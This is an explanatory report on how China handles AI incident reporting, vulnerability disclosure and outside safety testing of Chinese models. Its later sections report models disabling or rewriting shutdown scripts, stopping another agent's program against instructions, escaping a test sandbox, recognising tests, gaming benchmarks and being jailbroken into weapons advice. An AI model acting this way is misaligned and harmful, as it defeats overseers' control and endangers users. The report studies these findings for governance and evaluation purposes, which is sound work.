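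By one o'clock the startup probably won't know why the server was open. Its first report can give the basic facts: which systems the leak affected, when and where it happened, its type and level, the harm so far and the steps taken. The official form allows another 72 hours after that report to give the cause, according to AnJie Broad, but only 24 in China Law Library's translation. A careful company would work to the shorter limit. A full review is due within 30 days after the incident is resolved, according to China Law Library, or within 30 days of the incident itself, according to AnJie Broad.

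The same leak could fall under a different level in TC260's guide. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, so the startup might reasonably call this a mass leak of sensitive personal data, which is level 2. Both levels call for an immediate report, but a company with a separate plan for each level could start the wrong plan.

If the visitor had copied 900,000 records, the startup could have classed the leak as general, a category the reporting website has no option for. The Personal Information Protection Law would still require it to notify the authorities, and usually the people affected, whatever the number of records. Because companies make the first classification themselves, the threshold gives them a reason to count carefully, and perhaps conservatively. If a cloud contractor had noticed the leak first, its contract should have obliged it to tell the startup promptly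 and help with the report.

### Flaws that a model finds in other software

In 2021, MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued rules on software vulnerabilities. These rules have become more relevant to model developers now that models find flaws in large numbers. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to MIIT's platform within two days and repair it. People who find flaws in someone else's product are encouraged to tell its maker and report to official platforms. They generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, or pass an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

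When Z.ai's models find a flaw in the Linux kernel, the company can therefore tell the kernel's maintainers in other countries. Sending the same details to a foreign testing institute would be risky while the flaw is still secret. Z.ai's public ledger of vulnerabilities fits these rules because it can record that a flaw exists without describing it.

A developer may have less freedom than the word "encouraged" suggests, and most Chinese developers probably remember what happened to Alibaba Cloud. In November 2021 one of its engineers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a huge number of programs, and reported it to the foundation that maintains the tool. MIIT learned of the flaw from others about two weeks later. It suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership on its threat-sharing platform for six months, although Alibaba hadn't written the software.

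Early reports let MIIT warn hospitals and banks before criminals learn of a flaw, but they also give the state a supply of unrepaired flaws. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), traced how reports to MIIT can reach bodies linked to China's intelligence service. A foreign maintainer who learns of a flaw from a Chinese model would be wise to repair it quickly, since Chinese officials may know about it too.

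It is less clear how the 2021 rules apply to a flaw in a model. They were written for faults in hardware and software that the maker can patch. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model, and the developer may need to retrain the model to block it.

### DeepSeek's open database and Mindgard's emails

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 became famous, the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. Wiz's researchers told *Wired* that they wrote to every DeepSeek address they could find or guess. The company closed the database within an hour, but the researchers said they had received no reply.

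DeepSeek fixed the leak quickly, but only after an outsider found it, and others could have found it first. The leak predated the CAC's reporting measures. Even under them, DeepSeek might not have had to report it as significant, because a million lines of logs can come from far fewer than a million people. A provider that records conversations to spot abuse also holds more private data that could leak, so the standard's detection requirements make secure storage more important.

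Moonshot took much longer to respond in 2026. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found in July that it could jailbreak two models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, into giving advice on biological weapons and assassinations. It emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later. bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026) reports that, according to Mindgard, Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked it for comment in September. Mindgard published its findings on 12 September.

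Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, was talking to Mindgard and had begun an internal review. It also told Mindgard that its models had refused such requests at a high rate in internal tests. Both companies could be right, because a model may refuse nearly every direct request for a weapon and still comply when given a long set of instructions designed to get round its refusals.

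Mindgard sells security tests and gains from publicity, and Mint reports that its researchers did not establish whether the models' weapons advice would work. Mindgard also believed that a compromised K2.6 could let hackers run code on the computers connected to the model and launch attacks over the internet from there. This problem may be easier for Moonshot to address than the weapons advice, because it can close that route on its own servers without retraining the model.

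Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, the day Mindgard sent its first email, so even a prompt reply would probably have come too late to affect that release. Outside warnings are most useful before publication, and to receive them in time a developer needs a known address for security reports and somebody who reads them. SAMR's rule on complaint channels partly addresses this, but it lets providers set their own deadline and gives no special treatment to reports of dangerous behaviour.

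A researcher who gets no reply could also try the 12387 hotline, since the CAC's measures encourage members of the public to report serious cybersecurity incidents. The hotline is better suited to reporting a leaking database than a jailbreak that has not yet harmed anyone.

### Enforcement

The CAC punishes companies and publicises some of the cases. On 16 September 2025 it published ten involving network security, personal information and AI rules. One concerned a technology company in Zhejiang and the safety assessment required for synthetic media, according to Digital Policy Alert. Other companies can learn from these examples what officials are looking for, but the regulator chose the cases, so they don't show how often providers break the rules.

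Lawyers at Fangda Partners warn that the CAC may take down public AI services that have not filed, particularly those with many users or illegal output. In *China Trends and Developments*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) cite the criminal prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, over pornographic content that its AI generated. A Shanghai court convicted two of the app's developers in September 2025, and they appealed.

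Prosecutors in the case went further than a fine or a takedown by treating the service's operators as responsible for text that a model wrote in private chats. This gives small operators a strong reason to monitor users closely, but probably less reason to look for biological or cyber misuse, because no comparable prosecution of a provider over such misuse has drawn the same attention.

Yin and colleagues advise companies to keep audit reports, training records and management correspondence, since these can reduce their liability when regulators investigate. The CAC's measures also offer leniency to companies with documented precautions. Good records help a company prove that it was careful, but the police inspections of 2026 suggest that producing them can become a compliance department's main work.

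### What the public does not learn

Most of what a provider reports stays with the authorities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets criteria for rating countries' arrangements. For incident reporting, the criteria are whether a country has an official channel, legal duties to report, coverage of near misses, formal arrangements for sharing information, published records of specific incidents and an official response to incidents listed in public databases.

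China has an official channel and legal duties for cybersecurity incidents, and deadlines for agencies to pass serious reports upward. These arrangements cover AI services but were not designed around AI. They handle near misses less well because the CAC's definition of an incident requires actual harm, so a model that breaks out of its test environment and damages nothing would not count. Other developers could learn from an event like Kimi K3's escape from the British institute's sandbox, but a Chinese company that saw the same thing in its own laboratory would have no clear duty under these measures to tell anybody.

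Published records are also limited. The CAC's enforcement examples describe violations it has punished; they are not a register of incidents with their causes and repairs. A hospital choosing between two models can't look up how often either provider has reported a leak.

Developers could publish their own incident reports, but neither the CAC's measures nor TC260's guide generally requires it. The public first learned about DeepSeek's database from Wiz and about Kimi's jailbreak from Mindgard. Z.ai's ledger comes closer to regular disclosure, but it lists flaws in other people's software, not failures of Z.ai's models. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has also reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results.

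Companies have understandable reasons not to report incidents publicly. A public report can attract lawsuits, help attackers and frighten investors, and the CAC's measures offer leniency for reporting to officials but not for reporting publicly. Keeping a fault secret is sensible until it is repaired, but harder to justify months afterwards, when the main effect is that competitors repeat the mistake.

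### Copies that nobody monitors

All these duties depend on the provider being able to see what users are doing, and the rules extend to models that run on phones. SAMR requires the user to activate such a service through official channels at first use. The phone must check the model's answers against keyword lists and keep safety logs, which the system uploads when the phone is online or lets someone export. The provider sends updated lists and security patches, and repeatedly reminds users who have put off a major update.

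A developer cannot monitor how people use downloaded weights, so it cannot notice that thousands of them have started using the same jailbreak. If a server running the downloaded model leaks chat records, the developer has nothing to report and may never hear of the leak. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one download can serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and people can pass copies on.

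Copies of a model that power a public Chinese chatbot come back under supervision, because the company running the chatbot is a service provider. Misuse of private copies is usually discovered through the victims. Security companies study an attack, find traces of a model in the attacker's tools and work backwards.

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that China lacks adequate means of assessing open models and tracking how they spread. According to AI Safety in China, they propose a permanent centre where companies, safety experts and regulators would assess open models by ability and by how widely they could circulate. They did not think open models urgently needed regulation yet, but warned that a jump in ability could change that. Such a centre could track altered versions on public download sites, but not copies on private servers.

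Public warnings can reach some of the people whom developers can't. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a user's computer, spread rapidly in China. MIIT's vulnerability database published a warning about certain versions on 5 February. In March CNCERT warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make the program leak data. CNCERT now has separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times.

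A developer that finds a serious fault in published weights could do the same by posting a notice on the download page.

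## Checking a developer's safety claims from outside

Providers send their safety assessments to the CAC, which does not publish them. A company choosing between two Chinese models therefore has to rely on what the developers disclose and what outsiders find in their own tests.

### How much developers publish

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It counted the models for which the developer had published a safety result that a reader could tie to that particular model. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, 31 models (3.6%) had such a result, and only nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch.

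According to the news site Arab48, the researchers listed 741 product models and 116 research models, with each one's public release date, licence and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. A document counted if it gave a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. General statements that the developer had tested the model or trained it to be safe did not count. By this rule, DeepSeek's assurance that it red-teams its models throughout development does not count, but its "moderate" rating for R1 does, although it came eight months late.

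SemiAnalysis also did not count a flagship's result toward its smaller versions. If a developer tested its largest model thoroughly and released seven smaller ones with it, SemiAnalysis counted a disclosed result for only one release in eight. This is strict but sensible, because a small version may refuse less reliably than the flagship. But it makes a company's percentage depend on how many sizes it publishes and how it names them. A company with a big family of models, such as Alibaba, will look worse than an equally careful one that releases a single model a year. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank the companies by safety.

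A missing result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. SemiAnalysis found no disclosure for 813 of the releases and said the companies could have tested them privately. (Reuters does not explain how it classed the remaining 13.) Private testing for content safety is likely, since a provider can't file a public chatbot in China without measuring its qualified rate and its refusals. Developers have no comparable duty to test for severe risks, so there is less reason to assume that those who publish no results have tested privately. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests spanning cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3 covered only cyber risks.

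No equivalent count exists for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or safety reports for some major launches, but the percentage of all their releases with such a document, including minor and experimental ones, might also be low.

Even a disclosure that meets SemiAnalysis's rule can be hard to check. When Tencent launched Hy4 in November, after the count had closed, it said it had restricted the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work such as finding and fixing flaws. Sunil and Baptista, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, report that Tencent left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Such a limit stays in the weights when Tencent publishes them. Tencent also said that its own specialists had found no sign of higher risk that Hy4 would help users break into software,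 and that the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier.

Both statements give conclusions about a named model, but a customer would also need to know what "higher" is being compared with, which tests the specialists used and how hard they tried. Tencent has promised to publish a report on its safety testing alongside the weights. That report will show whether the conclusions rest on tests an outsider could repeat.

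### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, grades companies instead of counting documents. For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public material, such as model cards and research papers, and surveyed the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

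| Company | Overall | Average | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
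| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three Chinese companies rank in the lower half, below Meta and above the French company Mistral, which came last. DeepSeek had a D in the winter 2025 edition. Z.ai fell from D to D-minus, and Alibaba's grade did not change.

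All three failed in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities, trials of how much a model helps people do something harmful, outside testing before launch and rewards for reporting flaws. Z.ai and Alibaba got their best scores in current harms, where they beat Meta and xAI. That area includes safety benchmarks, privacy and watermarking, and Chinese law already regulates the last two.

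The reviewers gave the companies little credit for obeying the law. In their recommendations, they wrote that the Chinese ratings largely reflect the regulatory environment, and they called deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity" about highly advanced AI. Reviewers for the winter edition had been somewhat more favourable. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, they thought that binding rules on labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

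Since the grades rest mostly on public material, a company that does careful work but publishes little will do badly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey. Taking part is one of the indicators. Z.ai did answer, and the reviewers called it more transparent than its Chinese peers, yet its average is only 0.01 above Alibaba's. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether the seven experts agreed about a company.

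The Index's grades also go out of date quickly. Its evidence stops before Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights and before DeepSeek's outside assessment came out. The Index can support a judgment about how a company organises and explains its safety work, but finding out how a particular model behaves requires testing it.

### Two tests of DeepSeek's models

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested V4.1 Flash-1017, the updated version of DeepSeek's current model. It took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek and used the public API, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The 34 evaluations checked whether the model, acting as an agent, would go beyond a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people.

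The model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios that involved blackmail or access to dangerous tools. In tests with software meant to shut it down, the model disabled the software 39% of the time when it was warned only that shutdown was imminent, and 2% of the time when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

Fangcun's researchers attribute this to the model's "drive to finish the job", and the drop to 2% supports that explanation. A model that resists shutdown because it interrupts the task can stop once the user says that stopping is acceptable, while a model acting to keep itself running would have reason to disobey that instruction too. A business can easily add the sentence to its agent's instructions.

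Clear instructions did not always work, though. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with it. Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, told Global Times that an agent can cause harm at any point while it works, and that developers can't rely on training alone to prevent this. He wants outside monitoring and protection while the model is running.

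By contrast, DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's test of a different DeepSeek model, published on 26 November as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two sides fixed the fee in advance, whatever the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and tested it with and without guardrails, the protective filters placed around a model.

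| Risk area | Findings for V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps users find and exploit vulnerabilities; cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks; may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with reading DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemical | Substantial knowledge, but behind the strongest models in the comparison |
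| Harmful manipulation | Covert attempts easier to spot than its predecessor's; avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but less than other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself or to act covertly for long; rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them |

In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight models and the best closed models. But its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting the attack to get past the model's defences. Guardrails raised its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. A less capable model can therefore be riskier to deploy than a more capable one with better protection.

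The contract's terms block the obvious ways a client could shape a report, but they can't remove an evaluator's interest in being hired again, a problem financial auditors share. Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* reports that Concordia AI has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei. Concordia also wrote its open-weight framework with Z.ai, whose model is one of the comparisons. The published findings include several that DeepSeek is unlikely to have welcomed, which is some evidence that the terms held. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment on the assessment.

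Concordia AI also had only API access, so it could send inputs to V4 Pro and read the outputs. Its assessment shows how well the model resists clever prompts, but not what happens when somebody retrains it on harmful examples. In the framework they wrote together, Concordia AI and Z.ai tell developers to try such retraining before they publish weights.

The assessment also came too late to have much influence on the decision to release V4-Pro, though it could inform people still running the model. It appeared 15 weeks after the date in the model's name, and by then DeepSeek had announced that it would move all API customers from V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash.

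The match between the two shutdown figures, 39% and 40%, is probably a coincidence, because the tests used different models and set-ups. Fangcun used the public service, while Concordia AI's 40% is the figure without guardrails. Still, two separate teams found DeepSeek models interfering with their own shutdown, too often for one unusual run to explain the results.

Commissioned tests are becoming more common. Before releasing Hy4 with open weights, Tencent had Fangcun and Alice, an Israeli-American startup, assess the model's risks. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reports the view of Cheng Yuan of Concordia AI that independent third parties are the key to increasing trust in results. Readers can test that claim against each new report by checking who could block publication, what access the testers had, and whether any findings would embarrass the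 client.

### Tracking many models, with and without their names

Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that applies the same tests to models from many companies. Its first edition covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in the third quarter of 2025, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. The platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score in each of four areas: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

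The capability score comes from benchmarks of skills that could cause harm, such as exploiting a vulnerability or correcting a failed biological procedure. The platform measures safety with benchmarks of refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and honesty. A Risk Index combines the two. If two models are equally good at hacking, the one that refuses far more harmful requests gets the lower index. The GPT and Claude families could therefore have steadily low indices in 2025, even though most of the strongest models were closed American ones.

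That is a fair way to combine the two scores for a hosted service. For published weights, it overstates the model's safety because it counts refusals that someone who downloads the weights can remove. A reader judging an open release should look at the capability score first.

In the year before that first edition, the highest Risk Index for any model rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then fell in the first three areas, while those for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. Refusals were weak almost everywhere. On one test of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

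The trend since then has been mixed. Concordia AI's publication AI Safety in China reported in its headline for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control was stagnating. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026, and the August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold. The new version may score models differently, so models have not necessarily become several times more dangerous. The direction of the change is easier to trust than its size, because test results for GLM-5.3 that summer also point to higher risk.

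CAICT also tests models, but companies mostly choose whether to take part. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies registered for the 2026 assessments, and CAICT scheduled the tests for June and July and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. The categories include coding model safety, smartphones with AI features, and agents. A buyer can learn from a certificate that a model passed, but not which other models the company chose not to submit.

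CAICT has been the most regular of the Chinese testers. Its safety benchmark has produced new results every quarter, but it does not publicly attribute scores to companies, as ChinAI's *Abandoned?* noted in 2025. Its most informative published test covers 15 open-source coding models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Z.ai's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one a controllable risk, three low, nine medium and two high. AI Safety in China gives the detail behind the ratings:

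- People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes.
- The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks.
- Asked to rewrite code for a malicious purpose, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

These figures are from July 2025 and are a poor guide to today's models. Still, CAICT was unusually frank for an institution so close to the ministry that promotes the industry. But ChinAI found that CAICT anonymises most of its results, so a company that had built its product on one of the two high-risk models would generally struggle to find out. Anonymity probably helps persuade developers to take part, but it also removes the commercial penalty that would make them fix faults quickly.

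### Tests by foreign governments

Foreign governments name the models they test. CAISI, the American testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks and published the results on 30 September 2025. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, the DeepSeek models complied with harmful requests in 95% to 100% of tests that used publicly known jailbreaks, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models. In tests where an attacker tried to hijack an agent, R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models.

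CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, so the results describe the model that anyone could download, without DeepSeek's filters. That is the right test for a company that plans to host the model itself, but it makes the comparison with American models less fair. Two of them, GPT-5 and Opus 4, are closed, so CAISI presumably had to reach them through their makers' services, with whatever protections those services add.

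Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, used the findings to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His department contains the agency that did the testing, and the administration had ordered tests of Chinese frontier models as a matter of policy. These political circumstances are a reason to read the framing sceptically, but other laboratories could download the same weights and repeat the jailbreaks, which is a better safeguard than trusting the tester.

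The British AI Security Institute has also tested Chinese models. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a July 2026 newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, reported the institute's finding that users could get past DeepSeek's cyber safeguards just by asking again after a refusal. If a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, the national standard's pass mark, and each attempt is independent, a user who asks five times has a 23% chance of getting an answer, and one who asks ten times has a 40% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests will fail every time, but a test that asks each question only once will miss this weakness.

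The same institute was testing Moonshot's Kimi K3 in August when the model got around its sandbox. Testers rely on the sandbox to record what an agent does and contain the effects. If a model can get out, the tester's record may be incomplete, and a developer who used a weaker sandbox before release might not have noticed anything.

### Evaluation awareness

Fangcun and Concordia AI both cautioned in their results that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that some models can now tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly.

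Concordia AI audited the logs of its tests for signs that models suspected they were being tested. It found them often on two widely used benchmarks, one for shutdown resistance and one for agents that turn against their operators. This method catches models that write down their suspicion but generally misses those that react to the signs of a test without mentioning them, so it is likely to underestimate how often models suspect a test.

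A little arithmetic shows how far awareness can distort a result. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Let *m* be how often it misbehaves in those runs, and *n* how often it misbehaves in the rest. The tester observes

*p* = *a* × *m* + (1 − *a*) × *n*

but wants to know *n*, which is closer to what will happen in real use. Take Fangcun's 2%, and suppose the model recognised the test in nine runs out of ten and always behaved well in those. The whole 2% then comes from the remaining tenth, and *n* is 20%. If the model behaved the same whether or not it recognised the test, *n* is 2%. Both cases fit the published figure.

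The error can also go the other way. A model that concludes it is in an artificial exercise may treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle and rewrite it, when it would have left a real one alone. The 39% may therefore overstate the danger in ordinary use. Correcting for this awareness requires knowing how the model behaves both when it takes the task for a test and when it doesn't.

Tests of ability can also give misleading scores. A model may deliberately do worse if it expects a high score to lead to restrictions, a behavior TC260 listed in its latest framework. A model may also score higher than its ability warrants. Concordia AI saw that V4 Pro tended to search for the answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, though it saw few cases of an exact shortcut. Tencent disclosed in October that agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web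 in ways it had not intended. Sunil and Baptista report that, according to researchers, agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Alibaba's map service. Tencent said its review found no deliberate targeting.

Any rules that rely on testing before release have these problems, though not equally. The problems affect the national standard's question banks less. If a model refuses a blunt question about bomb-making because it suspects a test, it will also refuse a real user who types the same words, since it can't tell the two apart. Agent tests are more vulnerable because the tester has to build a simulated office, a set of files and a shutdown script, and the model may notice small signs of artificiality that a real company's systems don't contain. China's planned mandatory standard for agents will have to rely on such tests.

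Developers can't monitor open models after release, so the case for their safety depends more on pre-launch test results than it does for closed models. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, makes those results less reliable.

Testers can respond by making scenarios more realistic, varying them so that the model can't recognise a famous benchmark, and comparing runs with and without signs of awareness. Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's chief executive, told Global Times that limited access to the inner workings of closed models holds outside researchers back, while open weights give them more room for scrutiny. Someone with the weights can in principle examine what happens inside the model during a test, instead of relying on what it writes about its own reasoning. Such methods are still immature, and neither DeepSeek test used them.

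### Whether foreign yardsticks miss what matters in China

A common defence of Chinese developers is that foreign tests overlook China's circumstances and culture, and above all content safety, on which Chinese companies spend most of their effort. Chinese researchers have made this argument more often than the companies have. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not immediately comment on their winter grades in the AI Safety Index, and DeepSeek also did not comment on the findings of Fangcun, which is Chinese. The closest thing to a collective answer is a 2025 article in *Science* that employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek signed, which defended China's rules more than any model's results.

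A November 2025 report by CAICT, summarised by AI Safety in China, gives the argument some support. CAICT found that Chinese and foreign evaluations test in similar ways, but foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones mostly check whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values.

On political content, the defence is right that the result depends on the standard used. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Communist Party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2% to 3% for American models, and treated this as a fault. Under SAMR's standard, an answer fails if it conflicts with core socialist values. The same reply to a question about Chinese history could therefore count against a model in CAISI's evaluation and in its favour under SAMR's standard. Neither result would help a customer find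 out whether the model will write malware.

Chinese testers also notice things that a foreign benchmark would probably miss. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, jointly tested R1 and read the model's reasoning as well as its answers. They found sensitive material in 6% of the reasoning, according to ChinAI. A tester who read only the final answers could have judged those conversations clean.

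The defence fails on severe risks, because attack code works the same way in any culture. CAICT found that coding models from Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek produced working attack code for amateurs in about a third of attempts. Fangcun and Concordia AI, both in Beijing, found agents that interfere with their own shutdown, as well as safeguards that fail under determined jailbreaking. In Concordia AI's first monitoring report, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 on jailbreak resistance tests, which fits CAISI's comparison from the same autumn.

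Concordia AI's platform uses several benchmarks from researchers outside China, so its results agree with those of foreign testers partly because both use some of the same questions. CAICT's results are stronger evidence on this point because CAICT is a state institution running its own assessment.

In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, staff at Chinese laboratories say they use Western evaluators to judge new models. One researcher responsible for training agents took some cues on safety from METR, an American organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

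The stronger complaint about foreign criticism is that much of it is out of date. CAISI's 2025 jailbreak figures for DeepSeek cover R1 and V3.1, which the company has since replaced several times. Among the later models, Fangcun found V4.1 Flash close to or level with leading closed models in several areas, and Concordia AI found V4 Pro with guardrails at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.
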